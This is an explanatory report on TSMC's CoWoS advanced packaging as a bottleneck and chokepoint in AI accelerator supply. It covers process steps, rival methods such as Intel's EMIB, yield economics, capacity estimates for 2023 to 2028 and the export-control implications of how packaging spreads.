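# Advanced packaging as a chokepoint in AI chip supply

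## What advanced packaging does in an AI chip

Advanced packaging is the stage of semiconductor manufacturing that joins several dies in one package, with connections far denser than a circuit board allows. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a processed wafer. AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, need advanced packaging because each consists of processor dies and stacks of memory that must sit very close together. In industry terms, the front end is the fabrication of circuits on wafers, and the back end is the assembly, packaging and testing that follow. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates most of the world's advanced dies and also packages most AI accelerators, using a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate).

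TSMC has run CoWoS in volume since 2012, and demand for it jumped when generative AI arrived in late 2022. Since then, chip designers have wanted more of it than TSMC can supply, and it has also mattered to governments, especially the US government, that want a say in which countries obtain AI chips. CoWoS looks like a good point of control because one firm performs it in one place.

### From blank wafer to finished package

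NVIDIA's Blackwell, a data-centre accelerator, is a convenient example because its parts come from several countries. NVIDIA designs the chip and pays other companies to make it.

TSMC starts with a blank silicon disc, or wafer, 300 millimetres across and builds up the circuits on it layer by layer. It does this in Taiwan and in Phoenix, Arizona. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the first American-made Blackwell wafer in Phoenix in October 2025, which the company marked in *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

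Three other companies supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, every stack now in production comes from SK hynix or Samsung plants in South Korea or from Micron's plants in Taiwan and Japan. NVIDIA buys from all three companies, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The chip analysed in TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) came from a working server and had eight SK hynix stacks around two processor dies. The memory has to arrive before packaging starts, so a shortage of stacks delays the packaging of finished processors.

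TSMC packages the dies and memory together in Taiwan, about eight weeks before shipment by Epoch AI's estimate. It has no CoWoS capacity anywhere else. A Blackwell die from Phoenix therefore travels some 7,000 miles across the Pacific for packaging, Tom's Hardware notes, and then travels again for assembly into a server.

TrendForce, a market research firm, splits CoWoS into two steps, chip-on-wafer and on-substrate. In the chip-on-wafer step, the plant sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. Tiny metal contacts on the underside of each die meet contacts on the interposer, and signals pass from processor to memory through the wiring there. Many of these assemblies share one wafer. The plant separates them and, in the on-substrate step, fixes each one to a substrate, a laminated base whose coarser wiring leads down to the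 circuit board. The substrates come mainly from Japan and Taiwan. TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ mostly in the interposer. CoWoS-S has a silicon interposer, CoWoS-R has one built from layers of redistribution wiring, and CoWoS-L, the version in Blackwell, adds small pieces of silicon to that wiring where dies need the densest links.

A plant tests dies before mounting them, because one faulty die can spoil a package full of good, expensive memory, and tests the finished package afterwards. NVIDIA then hires contractors, including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, to assemble and test its final products. Foxconn and Wistron are setting up plants in Texas for this work, but the accelerators that go into the trays and racks they build there will still come from Taiwan.

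### Why the memory sits beside the processor

A processor can do arithmetic only on data that has reached it, and running a language model requires fetching an enormous amount of data. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), the chip must read the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and stored results from the text so far. In its technical account of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, NVIDIA describes this generation phase as fundamentally bound by the memory subsystem, which means that faster arithmetic helps little unless the data also arrives faster.

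NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA gives a peak transfer rate of 22 terabytes per second, but its product page lists 19.2 for the configuration it recommends for large installations. At the lower rate, the processor can read the entire memory in 15 milliseconds. The ordinary connection between the GPU and its host computer carries at most 256 gigabytes per second, so the same read would take more than a second. A model that had to fetch all of its weights over that connection for every token would be too slow for conversation, let alone for the long chains of reasoning that current systems run.

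The difference comes more from the number of wires than from the speed of each. An HBM4 stack exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 wires at once, twice as many as the previous generation, and a Rubin GPU has eight stacks. An interposer has room for that many wires between two chips, which a circuit board does not, and its wires take less energy to drive because they are short.

Advanced packaging also lets designers build a processor larger than a single die can be. A lithography tool can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once, the reticle limit, and designers of accelerators want more silicon than that. NVIDIA builds Rubin from two compute dies, each about as large as the limit allows, and links them inside the package so that they work as one GPU with 336 billion transistors. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA has also moved the input and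 output circuits onto separate small dies. That would explain why NVIDIA counts 12 chips in each Rubin GPU: two compute dies, eight memory stacks and presumably two dies for input and output.

### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A step in this sequence is a bottleneck if its capacity limits total output at a given time. It is a chokepoint if so few firms or states control it that they can deny it to others, whether or not capacity is short. CoWoS has been both for most of the AI boom. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* named it the primary limit on accelerator supply. Three years later TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The two conditions are easy to confuse because CoWoS meets both, but other steps meet only one.

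In 2025, advanced fabrication was a chokepoint but not the bottleneck. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of it at about 90 percent, so TSMC, or a government able to direct TSMC, could have refused advanced dies to almost anyone. Yet the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies for that year's production, compared with over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and over 90 percent of HBM by value. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory held back production in 2025. The shares are good evidence that fabrication did not, because most advanced wafers went to other products and an accelerator designer with enough money could have bid for more of them. They are weaker evidence of a packaging shortage, because CoWoS has few large uses outside AI and AI designers would take nearly all of it even if supply were ample. Evidence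 that CoWoS ran short has to come from elsewhere, such as Wei's remarks.

Fabrication capacity has since become scarce too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced processes were in short supply along with CoWoS in the third quarter of 2026. So within about a year, fabrication went from having spare capacity for AI to limiting it, while TSMC's power to refuse a customer hardly changed.

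Some packaging equipment comes close to being a bottleneck without being a chokepoint. In July 2026 equipment makers were waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders, and lead times were at least seven to nine months, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. A packaging line cannot open before its tools arrive, so late deliveries can set the pace of expansion. But the wait for orders had also raised fears of a price war among the equipment makers, and a supplier facing such competition cannot withhold its product for long, because a rival would take the order. This holds only for tools that several firms make.

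Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that a chokepoint can give power to states as well as to the firms that own it. Global economic networks, they argue, tend to converge on a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it to collect information on what passes through (the panopticon effect) or to cut an adversary off (the chokepoint effect). SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions, allows both. They add that the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions fit to use it, and that where a few states share the hubs, those states may have to act together. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage.

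Packaging fits this theory only in part. Farrell and Newman developed their cases for finance and the internet, and mention that similar processes seem to be at work in supply chains. A chip designer that leaves TSMC for another packager faces delay and the risk of defective packages, but it isn't cut off from other companies the way a bank that leaves SWIFT is cut off from all the banks that stay. Customers stay with TSMC because of its scale and accumulated experience, and a rival can build up both. Farrell and Newman also exclude trade in commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and packaging might in time become such a commodity.

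### Three kinds of diffusion

Diffusion of advanced packaging can mean that volume production spreads to other firms, to the same firms' plants in other countries, or to a state under export controls.

Shortages at TSMC are pushing demand towards other foundries and towards outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firms (OSATs), which package chips made by others, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026). Wang reports that TSMC's OSAT partners are adding capacity. Wei's remark about tight supply answered a question about competition from Intel, whose EMIB method links dies through small silicon bridges set in the substrate. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million of its own accelerators in 2028. This shift matters most to chip designers, who gain supply and some leverage over price. It may matter little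 to governments, since work that moves from TSMC to an OSAT in Taiwan stays in Taiwan.

A firm can also set up a step abroad without sharing it with another firm. TSMC has done this with fabrication in Phoenix, and its executives expect to have CoWoS running in Arizona before 2029. SK hynix is building a memory packaging plant in Indiana, planned for the second half of 2028. Customers would still depend on the same supplier, but an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan would no longer stop all production, and the new plant would be subject to another government's laws. Such moves therefore matter most to officials who worry about Taiwan. Some projects add both a new country and a new firm. Amkor, an American OSAT, is building a campus in Peoria, Arizona, and TSMC has agreed to buy packaging and test services from it for ten years.

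American export controls restrict the sale of advanced accelerators to Chinese customers, and NVIDIA described itself in February 2026 as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. The company names Huawei among its competitors. If advanced packaging spreads to firms such as Intel or Amkor, the chokepoint will remain, but different firms and allied governments will control it. If Chinese firms learn to package accelerators in volume, a refusal by TSMC will no longer stop them, however many plants open in Arizona, and the chokepoint will no longer constrain the country the controls target.

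Progress on one of these fronts is a poor guide to progress on the others. Packaging appears to be spreading to more firms sooner than fabrication, since Intel and the OSATs are winning packaging work while TSMC keeps roughly nine-tenths of advanced fabrication. In the United States, however, fabrication is ahead. TSMC's Phoenix plant makes Blackwell wafers in volume, but nobody there can yet put them through CoWoS.

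An accelerator needs every production step, so a government that can deny any one of them can stop the chip. If packaging ceased to be a chokepoint, fabrication would remain one, as would the EUV lithography machines that only one company sells. Control over packaging matters most when a buyer already has dies and memory and lacks only someone to join them. The number of governments needed to block a chip could rise or fall. If new packagers opened in several countries, more states would have to agree before a denial could work, while a CoWoS plant in Arizona would give Washington direct jurisdiction over work now done in Taiwan. It remains an open question whether control over AI chips would weaken sooner if packaging spread before fabrication did.

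## How hard the CoWoS process is to copy

The steps of CoWoS are publicly known. Amkor (2018) presented its own chip-on-wafer process in slides several years before the AI boom, with the same main steps in much the same order. A competent rival may still be unable to carry out those steps consistently on packages several times larger than any single die while ruining only one or two in every hundred.

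### The steps and the tools they need

The process starts with making the interposer, the step that most resembles chip fabrication. SemiAnalysis describes the sequence for CoWoS-S, the version with a silicon interposer. The plant coats a blank wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes a pattern of small openings and etches a deep hole at each one. It lines the holes with an insulator and a thin metal barrier, then fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will carry power and signals vertically through the interposer, although at this stage they stop partway into the wafer. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) lists their smallest size as 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep. The plant then builds layers of horizontal wiring on top of the vias. For each layer, it deposits an insulator, etches trenches in it, fills them with copper and polishes the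 surface flat. Finally, it adds copper pillars tipped with solder, where the dies will sit.

An interposer of this kind has wires but no transistors, so SemiAnalysis rejects the common description of it as a 65-nanometre product. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, gives 0.8 micrometres (800 nanometres) as the narrowest line in the silicon parts of CoWoS-L. Chipmakers have had lithography tools that can print such lines, using 365-nanometre ultraviolet light, for decades. Some interposers have finer wiring. Lecture slides from the engineering association IEEE give a pitch (the distance from the centre of one feature to the centre of the next) of 0.4 micrometres for an early CoWoS product, a programmable chip from Xilinx. That takes a somewhat newer tool, which uses 248-nanometre light, but no step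 of CoWoS needs EUV lithography.

Lithography is therefore not a major obstacle for a firm that runs a chip plant, even an old one. It is a bigger obstacle for a firm that only packages chips. SemiAnalysis notes that ASE and Amkor, two large OSATs, have had to buy silicon interposers or bridges from a foundry such as UMC of Taiwan.

Once the interposer wafer is ready, a machine picks up each tested die, turns its contacts downwards and sets it on the wafer. An oven then melts the solder under all the dies at once. The joints are microbumps, and the Xilinx product had more than 200,000 on one interposer. The plant washes out the flux (the chemical that helps solder bond) and fills the gap under each die with resin. This underfill absorbs mechanical stress that would otherwise fall on the bumps. The plant then moulds more resin around the dies and polishes the top flat.

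The plant next turns the wafer over and grinds down the back until the copper vias show through and the interposer is about 100 micrometres thick, roughly as thick as a sheet of paper. According to SemiAnalysis, the moulded dies can be stiff enough to support the thinned wafer without a separate carrier. The plant then adds larger solder bumps, called C4 bumps, to the back and saws the wafer into modules. It solders each module to a substrate, fits a lid or a stiffening ring and tests the result.

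The connections become coarser toward the circuit board. The bump pitches below are typical figures from *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on the layout of multi-die chips. The line widths come from Hu and colleagues and from TSMC's *CoWoS®* product page.

| Feature | Typical size | How a plant makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring in silicon | lines from 0.8 µm wide, finer in some products | older optical lithography, etching, copper plating |
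| Wiring in polymer | lines from 2 µm wide | older optical lithography, copper plating |
| Through-silicon vias | from 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep | lithography, deep etching, copper plating |
| Microbumps, die to interposer | 30–60 µm pitch | coarse lithography, plating |
| C4 bumps, interposer to substrate | 150–200 µm pitch | coarse lithography, plating |
| Solder balls, substrate to board | 500–1,000 µm pitch | mechanical placement |

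### Versions of CoWoS, and Intel's bridges

The silicon interposer of CoWoS-S becomes harder to make as it grows. To make one larger than a reticle, the plant has to print several adjoining fields with different masks and make the wires meet at the borders, a process called stitching. With four masks, TSMC reached about 2,500 square millimetres, which it counts as three reticles of 830 square millimetres each. Beyond four masks, Hu and colleagues write, output falls and errors at the borders become hard to control. Fewer large interposers also fit on each wafer, and a single defect ruins more silicon. TSMC now offers CoWoS-S up to 3.3 reticles and recommends the other versions for anything bigger.

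CoWoS-R uses a copper-and-polymer interposer, which is flexible and absorbs some of the strain between the dies and the substrate, but its lines are more than twice as wide as the finest lines in silicon. TSMC has made CoWoS-R in volume since 2023.

For CoWoS-L, the plant forms copper posts on a carrier wafer, places small pieces of tested silicon among them, fills the gaps with moulding compound and polishes the surface. It adds a layer of wiring, mounts the processors and memory on top, and then wires the underside. Each silicon piece is smaller than a reticle, so it needs no stitching, and the plant can throw away a bad piece without losing the whole interposer. However, placing the pieces adds a good deal of work. In Hu and colleagues' test package, the plant had to position more than ten silicon pieces in the interposer before mounting the first processor. TSMC has made CoWoS-L in volume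 since 2024, starting at an interposer size of 3.5 reticles. A rival that copied only CoWoS-S, the best documented version, would have a process that the largest accelerators have outgrown.

Intel's EMIB replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges, embedded in the substrate only where two dies meet. The dies sit directly on top, with fine bumps over the bridges and coarse ones elsewhere. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* presents this design mainly as a way to avoid the cost of stitching. Small bridges also waste less silicon, using about 90 percent of a wafer's area compared with about 60 percent for large interposers, according to Intel figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

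The original EMIB had a weakness in power delivery. Current reaches most of a die straight up through the substrate, but it had to go around the bridge to reach the circuits above it, which connect to memory. EMIB-T, the newer version, has vias through the bridge. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, report Intel's claim that these vias cut the voltage drop by 68 to 80 percent. They call EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, but think Intel is still catching up because TSMC already ships interposers with built-in deep-trench capacitors to steady the power supply, while Intel has so far only disclosed concepts for them.

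Intel's EMIB achieves a result similar to CoWoS by a different method, which requires more of the substrate and less of the interposer. So although TSMC's particular solutions are hard to reproduce, a rival with other strengths may not need to.

### What goes wrong in a large package

Most of the difficulty comes from heat and size. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, and the laminate in a substrate expands roughly five times as much. Solder sets at a little over 200 degrees Celsius. As the assembly cools from there, a substrate free to shrink under a 75-millimetre interposer would contract almost 0.09 millimetres more than the silicon at each end, about half the distance between neighbouring C4 bumps. The solder joints prevent this, so the assembly bends instead. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable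 Glass Interposer* (2025) lists cracked dies, deformed substrates and misaligned contacts as possible results.

*Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, another 2023 TSMC paper, by Hou, Lee and colleagues, lists six main challenges for packages of this type, five of which concern parts that bend or that expand by different amounts. Die-attach equipment at the time could still handle a four-reticle interposer, which measures 65 millimetres on its longer side. At five or six reticles, the longer side grows to between 75 and 85 millimetres, and mounting the module on its substrate becomes the limiting step. Flux also gets harder to clean out, because it has to pass through narrower gaps under a wider piece of silicon.

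Other firms face the same problem at smaller sizes. Lightmatter, an American company that makes optical interconnects, mounted an interposer of about 2,100 square millimetres on an organic substrate. Ahmad and colleagues report that the module bowed by 59 micrometres at soldering temperature, enough to spoil joints. Lightmatter then held the substrate flat with a magnetic fixture, and more than 95 percent of the assemblies worked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs*, Intel developed a bonding process that keeps the die and the substrate at nearly the same temperature, so that they expand by more similar amounts. In 2026, Intel exhibited a much larger test package, 240 millimetres square, which Ahmad and colleagues saw was badly warped.

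Alignment is also demanding. If an interposer has 200,000 microbumps, all of which must work, and nothing else fails, a yield of 98 percent allows about one bad bump in ten million. Designers can relax this requirement by adding spare connections. Finer bumps make the problem worse. Intel has validated EMIB-T at a pitch of about 36 micrometres and is testing 25. Below that, Ahmad and colleagues note, each bump holds so little solder that short circuits and open joints become much more likely.

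The finished package must also shed the heat it generates. In TSMC tests that Ahmad and colleagues describe, a package with a 3.3-reticle interposer could shed about 2 kilowatts through an ordinary lid and cold plate, and up to 3 kilowatts without the lid. When TSMC formed tiny pillars on the backs of the processor dies and ran water between them, the figure passed 5 kilowatts. This required new sealants to keep the water from leaking as the package bends. TSMC used CoWoS-R for the experiment because its organic interposer tolerates warping better, although its wiring is coarser. Process engineers face many such trade-offs, and a diagram of the process does not show how TSMC settled them.

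### What a failed package costs

In May 2026 a TSMC vice president, Yuan Li-pen, said the yield of the company's 5.5-reticle CoWoS was above 98 percent. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports the remark and adds that EMIB-T had reportedly reached about 90 percent. In August another TSMC vice president, Jun He, said yields were consistently above 98 percent across several customers' products in volume production, and as high as 99 percent for some, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). These figures come from the seller, and neither article specifies which failures they include. But TSMC's customers can count their own losses, which limits how far the company could exaggerate.

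A simple model gives an idea of what such yields require. Suppose a package has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, each of the ten attachments succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the package. The yield is then *p*¹⁰, which is 98.0 percent if 99.8 percent of attachments succeed and 90.4 percent if 99 percent do. So a difference of less than one percentage point per attachment is enough to produce the gap between TSMC's stated yield and the one reported for Intel. Packages also fail for other reasons, such as faults in mounting the module, so if TSMC's figure covers the whole process, more than 99.8 percent of its attachments must succeed.

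Each failure costs as much as the packaging, dies and memory that are thrown away. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimate the cost of CoWoS at $900 to $1,000 for an accelerator of Rubin's class. The table uses $950 for CoWoS and an illustrative round figure of $5,000 for the dies and memory.

| Per 1,000 packages started | 99.8% per attachment | 99% per attachment |
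|---|---|---|
| Good packages | 980 | 904 |
| HBM stacks lost | 160 | 768 |
| Value of scrapped parts and work | $119,000 | $571,000 |
| Scrap cost per good package | $121 | $632 |

The lower yield adds about $500 to the cost of each working accelerator. That is large relative to the cost of packaging but small relative to the price of a leading accelerator, which runs to tens of thousands of dollars. Bernstein estimates that EMIB costs in the low hundreds of dollars per chip. At $300, with a yield of 90.4 percent, each good package would cost about $5,860 in parts and packaging, against $6,070 for CoWoS at 98 percent. Intel's process would remain cheaper per good package unless the dies and memory in each package cost more than about $7,400. Losing the memory in failed packages may matter more than the added cost, because a packager cannot quickly replace HBM when it is scarce.

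An eight-point gap in yield matters much more to a chip designer that can choose between packagers than to a buyer that TSMC refuses to serve. If only 93.3 percent of attachments succeeded, half of all packages would fail, and each good one would cost about $11,900 on the same assumptions. A government that badly wanted accelerators could accept that if it had twice as many dies and memory stacks as the working packages required. A rival's packaging yield therefore matters most for control over AI chips when dies or memory are also scarce.

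### A target that moves

TSMC keeps making its packages larger. According to its 2024 annual report, silicon interposers grew from one reticle to 3.3 over about a decade. Growth then sped up, reaching 3.5 reticles in 2024 and 5.5 in 2026. In April 2026, TSMC (2026) announced a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, and an even larger one for 2029. An earlier roadmap had aimed for 9.5 reticles by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC also plans a 40-reticle system for 2029 that would occupy most of a wafer.

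On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, C.C. Wei said that the company was making five-reticle packages in volume and that he believed nobody else could (张, *台积电法说会*). TSMC was also developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions. Jun He said that TSMC used to need about two years to develop each generation of CoWoS and now needs one, because it brings in equipment makers and material suppliers before the design is settled.

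Intel has announced similar plans. It says that EMIB-T already supports systems of more than six reticles in total area, and it aims to exceed eight in 2026 and twelve by 2028. The comparison is loose, because a system's total area may differ from the area of an interposer. At its finest bump pitch, Intel has validated only smaller packages. Ahmad and colleagues describe one with two reticles of silicon, and Intel hoped to certify one with 4.5 by the end of 2026.

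The growth in package size protects TSMC's lead in the market more than it protects the chokepoint. By the time a competitor can make a 5.5-reticle package reliably, TSMC's best customers may be designing for fourteen. But designers can also spread the same amount of silicon over more, smaller packages and connect them through circuit boards and cables, with some loss of speed and some extra energy use. A buyer without access to TSMC could therefore do a great deal with three-reticle packages of the kind TSMC had qualified by 2021.

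### Stacked dies and square panels

TSMC is also adopting hybrid bonding, which it sells as SoIC (System on Integrated Chips) and which joins one die directly to another without solder. Each die's face has small copper pads set in an insulator. TSMC polishes both faces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together so that the insulators stick, and then heats them so that the copper pads expand and fuse. TrendForce reports that TSMC reached a pitch of 6 micrometres in 2025 and plans 4.5 by 2029. At 6 micrometres, a square millimetre holds nearly 28,000 connections, compared with about 500 for microbumps at a pitch of 45.

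The process leaves very little room for dirt or misplacement. In an earlier TSMC experiment that SemiAnalysis describes, 98 percent of bonds worked when the die landed within half a micrometre of its target, and electrical resistance rose sharply in part of the test structure when it landed further off. The bonding machine can place dies more accurately if it works more slowly, so greater accuracy reduces output. Equipment has improved since then. *YAP+* (2025), which models bonding yield mathematically, uses 50 nanometres as the accuracy that current processes can achieve, and its modelled yields fall noticeably only as the pitch shrinks from 1 micrometre to 0.3. TSMC's 6-micrometre pitch is far from that limit. Placement alone should therefore not stop a well-equipped rival, but surface quality may. At pitches below about 5 micrometres, according to *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine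 Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, the main difficulties are warped wafers, uneven insulator and badly prepared copper. Intel obtained an electrical yield of only about 60 percent in two of three samples from a low-temperature version, though it called this a lower bound because of flaws in the test.

Hybrid bonding makes TSMC harder to copy because it moves part of packaging into chip fabs, where TSMC is strongest. TSMC's annual report for 2025 classes SoIC as a front-end technology and CoWoS as a back-end one. TSMC began volume production of SoIC with its 3-nanometre dies in 2025 and plans to stack dies from its future A14 process in 2029. A separate packager would need the foundry to prepare the dies' surfaces for bonding, which gives the foundry an advantage. How much this matters depends on whether chip designers need stacked processors. NVIDIA's Rubin places its two compute dies side by side,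 and a rival packager doesn't need to offer processor stacking as long as leading accelerators can do without it.

The change from round wafers to square panels may have the opposite effect. Large rectangular interposers fit badly on a round wafer. Nine square interposers of 5.5 reticles each fit on a 300-millimetre wafer in a three-by-three block and cover about 58 percent of it, close to Intel's figure for large interposers. At fourteen reticles each, a two-by-two block would measure about 305 millimetres from corner to corner, so only three interposers would fit and more than half of the wafer would be wasted.

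TSMC's answer is CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel. 黃 (2026), in *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, a commentary in the Taiwanese press, expects TSMC to introduce the first version in 2028. The first panels would be 310 millimetres square, followed by sizes of 510 by 510 and 750 by 620. The share of area in use would rise from about 45 percent to more than 80, and costs would fall by an estimated 10 percent. The 45 percent seems low for today's packages but about right for fourteen-reticle ones. The first panel has only a third more area than a wafer, so the larger gains would come with the later sizes. Chen (2026), in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*, reported in June that TSMC was speeding up the project and had put its suppliers under a gag order. In October TSMC described CoPoS as a way to control future costs.

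A panel process needs new equipment, and larger sheets are harder to keep flat. TSMC would have to solve those problems again, and some of what it has learned on round wafers would no longer be useful, while several other firms already work on panels. Ahmad and colleagues report that ASE has built wiring on a panel 600 millimetres square and cut it into four for assembly on existing machines. ASE's lines were 5 micrometres wide, which is too coarse to replace CoWoS-L. They also report that Resonac, a Japanese materials company, has made lines 2 micrometres wide on a 320-millimetre panel. Neither result amounts to volume production. Even so, rivals start closer to TSMC on panels than they did on wafers, and CoPoS will probably make copying somewhat easier once suitable tools are on the market.

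### From a sample to a production line

TSMC's own history gives some idea of how long it takes to turn a sample into a product. In 2023, Hou and colleagues showed a package with a 4.8-reticle interposer, a mechanical sample built to test whether the structure would hold together. A smaller version passed all its reliability tests, each run on one or two units. TSMC reached volume production of a 5.5-reticle package about three years later, in 2026, with the most experienced workforce in the field. The production design may differ from the one in the paper, so the interval is only a rough guide. 黃, a commentator, gives a similar estimate for customers who leave TSMC, expecting them to need at least two to three years for validation and transfer to volume production.

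Small samples are also weak evidence about yield. A line that spoils one package in ten will produce ten good ones in a row about 35 percent of the time, so a flawless batch of ten hardly distinguishes it from a line that spoils one in fifty. Intel's reported 90 percent yield for EMIB-T is also limited evidence, because it comes from technology validation, not mass production, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, as reported by TrendForce. Kuo considers it a good result, given Intel's long record of making ordinary EMIB in volume, but warns that going from 90 to 98 percent is far harder than getting to 90.

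TSMC publishes little of the packaging engineering that a rival would most need. Ahmad and colleagues counted three TSMC papers at the main packaging conference of 2026, compared with 11 from Samsung and 12 from Intel. TSMC keeps much of what it knows as trade secrets. Its employees registered more than 656,000 of them across the whole company between 2013 and 2025, and in 2025 it extended a programme for finding such innovations from chip fabrication to advanced packaging. The register could include settings for ovens, resins and polishing machines, which a competitor would have to work out by running its own line and scrapping packages.

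The technical record shows that CoWoS needs no machine as exclusive as an EUV scanner and that firms other than TSMC have carried out every main step. That record is not enough to tell whether a firm with a good sample can make tens of thousands of packages a month at a yield its customers accept. Only actual production can establish that, and its outward signs are installed capacity, customers' orders and finished accelerators.

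## Estimates of packaging capacity and shortage

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so any assessment of whether packaging limits the supply of accelerators has to start from analysts' estimates. The company discloses growth rates, packaging's share of revenue and an occasional remark about how tight supply is. Analysts estimate capacity from equipment orders and conversations with suppliers. They measure it in interposer wafers per month, usually as the rate TSMC could reach by the end of a given year.

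### Capacity from 2023 to 2028

For the early years, Epoch AI relies mainly on Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post on the semiconductor site SemiWiki. Nenni marked the 2025 and 2026 figures as estimates, so the figure for the end of 2025 was originally a forecast. For 2026, the table below uses a range from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which draws on a June report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News.

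The 2027 figure appears in Chen's July report, which attributes it to market chatter, and in 许's October article *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*, which is based on Taiwan's Commercial Times. The 2028 figure has weaker support because it comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a short digest of a single Taiwanese news story.

| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers per month | Growth on the year before |
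|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2027 (forecast) | 200,000 or more | 1.5 times |
| 2028 (forecast) | 260,000 | 1.3 times |

The growth column compares the middle of each range. TSMC's statements allow two rough checks on the series. In May 2026 the company said that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, as TrendForce reported. Five years at that rate multiply capacity by about 19, so 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would imply no more than about 10,600 in 2022. That fits well with the estimate of 13,000 to 16,000 for 2023. However, this confirms only the rate of growth, because the result would be the same if every figure in the table were a third too high.

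TSMC's revenue puts a rough upper limit on its packaging capacity. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10 percent of the company's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or a little more than $12 billion. Epoch AI assumes prices of $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer and $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer. It estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips spent $8.3 billion on 87 percent of capacity, which would make all of the capacity worth about $9.5 billion. At those prices, true capacity in 2025 could not have exceeded Epoch AI's estimate by much more than a quarter, or TSMC would have earned more from packaging than it did. The limit is probably lower, since TSMC also earns money from other kinds of packaging.

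### Why forecasts for 2026 disagreed

Forecasts for the end of 2026 have varied widely. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cited 90,000 wafers a month. The same year, the technology site TechSpot described a report that TSMC could reach 140,000 to 150,000 in 2026. Nenni's range of 90,000 to 110,000 was near the low end. Estimates from mid-2026 are closer to the highest of these forecasts than to the lowest.

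The estimates differ partly because TSMC changed its plans. *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* reports that the bank raised its forecast from 100,000 to at least 120,000 to 130,000. TSMC had decided to add capacity for 20,000 more 3-nanometre wafers, and Morgan Stanley reasoned that these would require more packaging. On this account, the earlier forecast was a fair description of a plan that TSMC later dropped. TSMC can revise its plans until it has to order the tools, which take six to nine months to arrive. It therefore had to settle most of its capacity for the end of 2026 by about that spring, which would explain why later estimates are closer together, mostly around 130,000.

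The estimates may also be similar because they share sources. Several of the articles trace back to a few Taiwanese newspapers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Analysts also count different things. A forecast of 100,000 wafers a month for 2026 might mean the average for the year or the rate at the end of it. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 over the year, the average is 100,000 but the final rate is 130,000. Some totals also include companies other than TSMC. The June report that TrendForce cites includes 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new OSAT capacity in its 2026 total of nearly 200,000 for the whole industry. That total is easy to confuse with the 200,000 that TSMC alone might reach a year later.

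### How Epoch AI's model works

Capacity figures do not show who used the capacity. Epoch AI estimates this with a model that compares supply and demand for advanced logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM.

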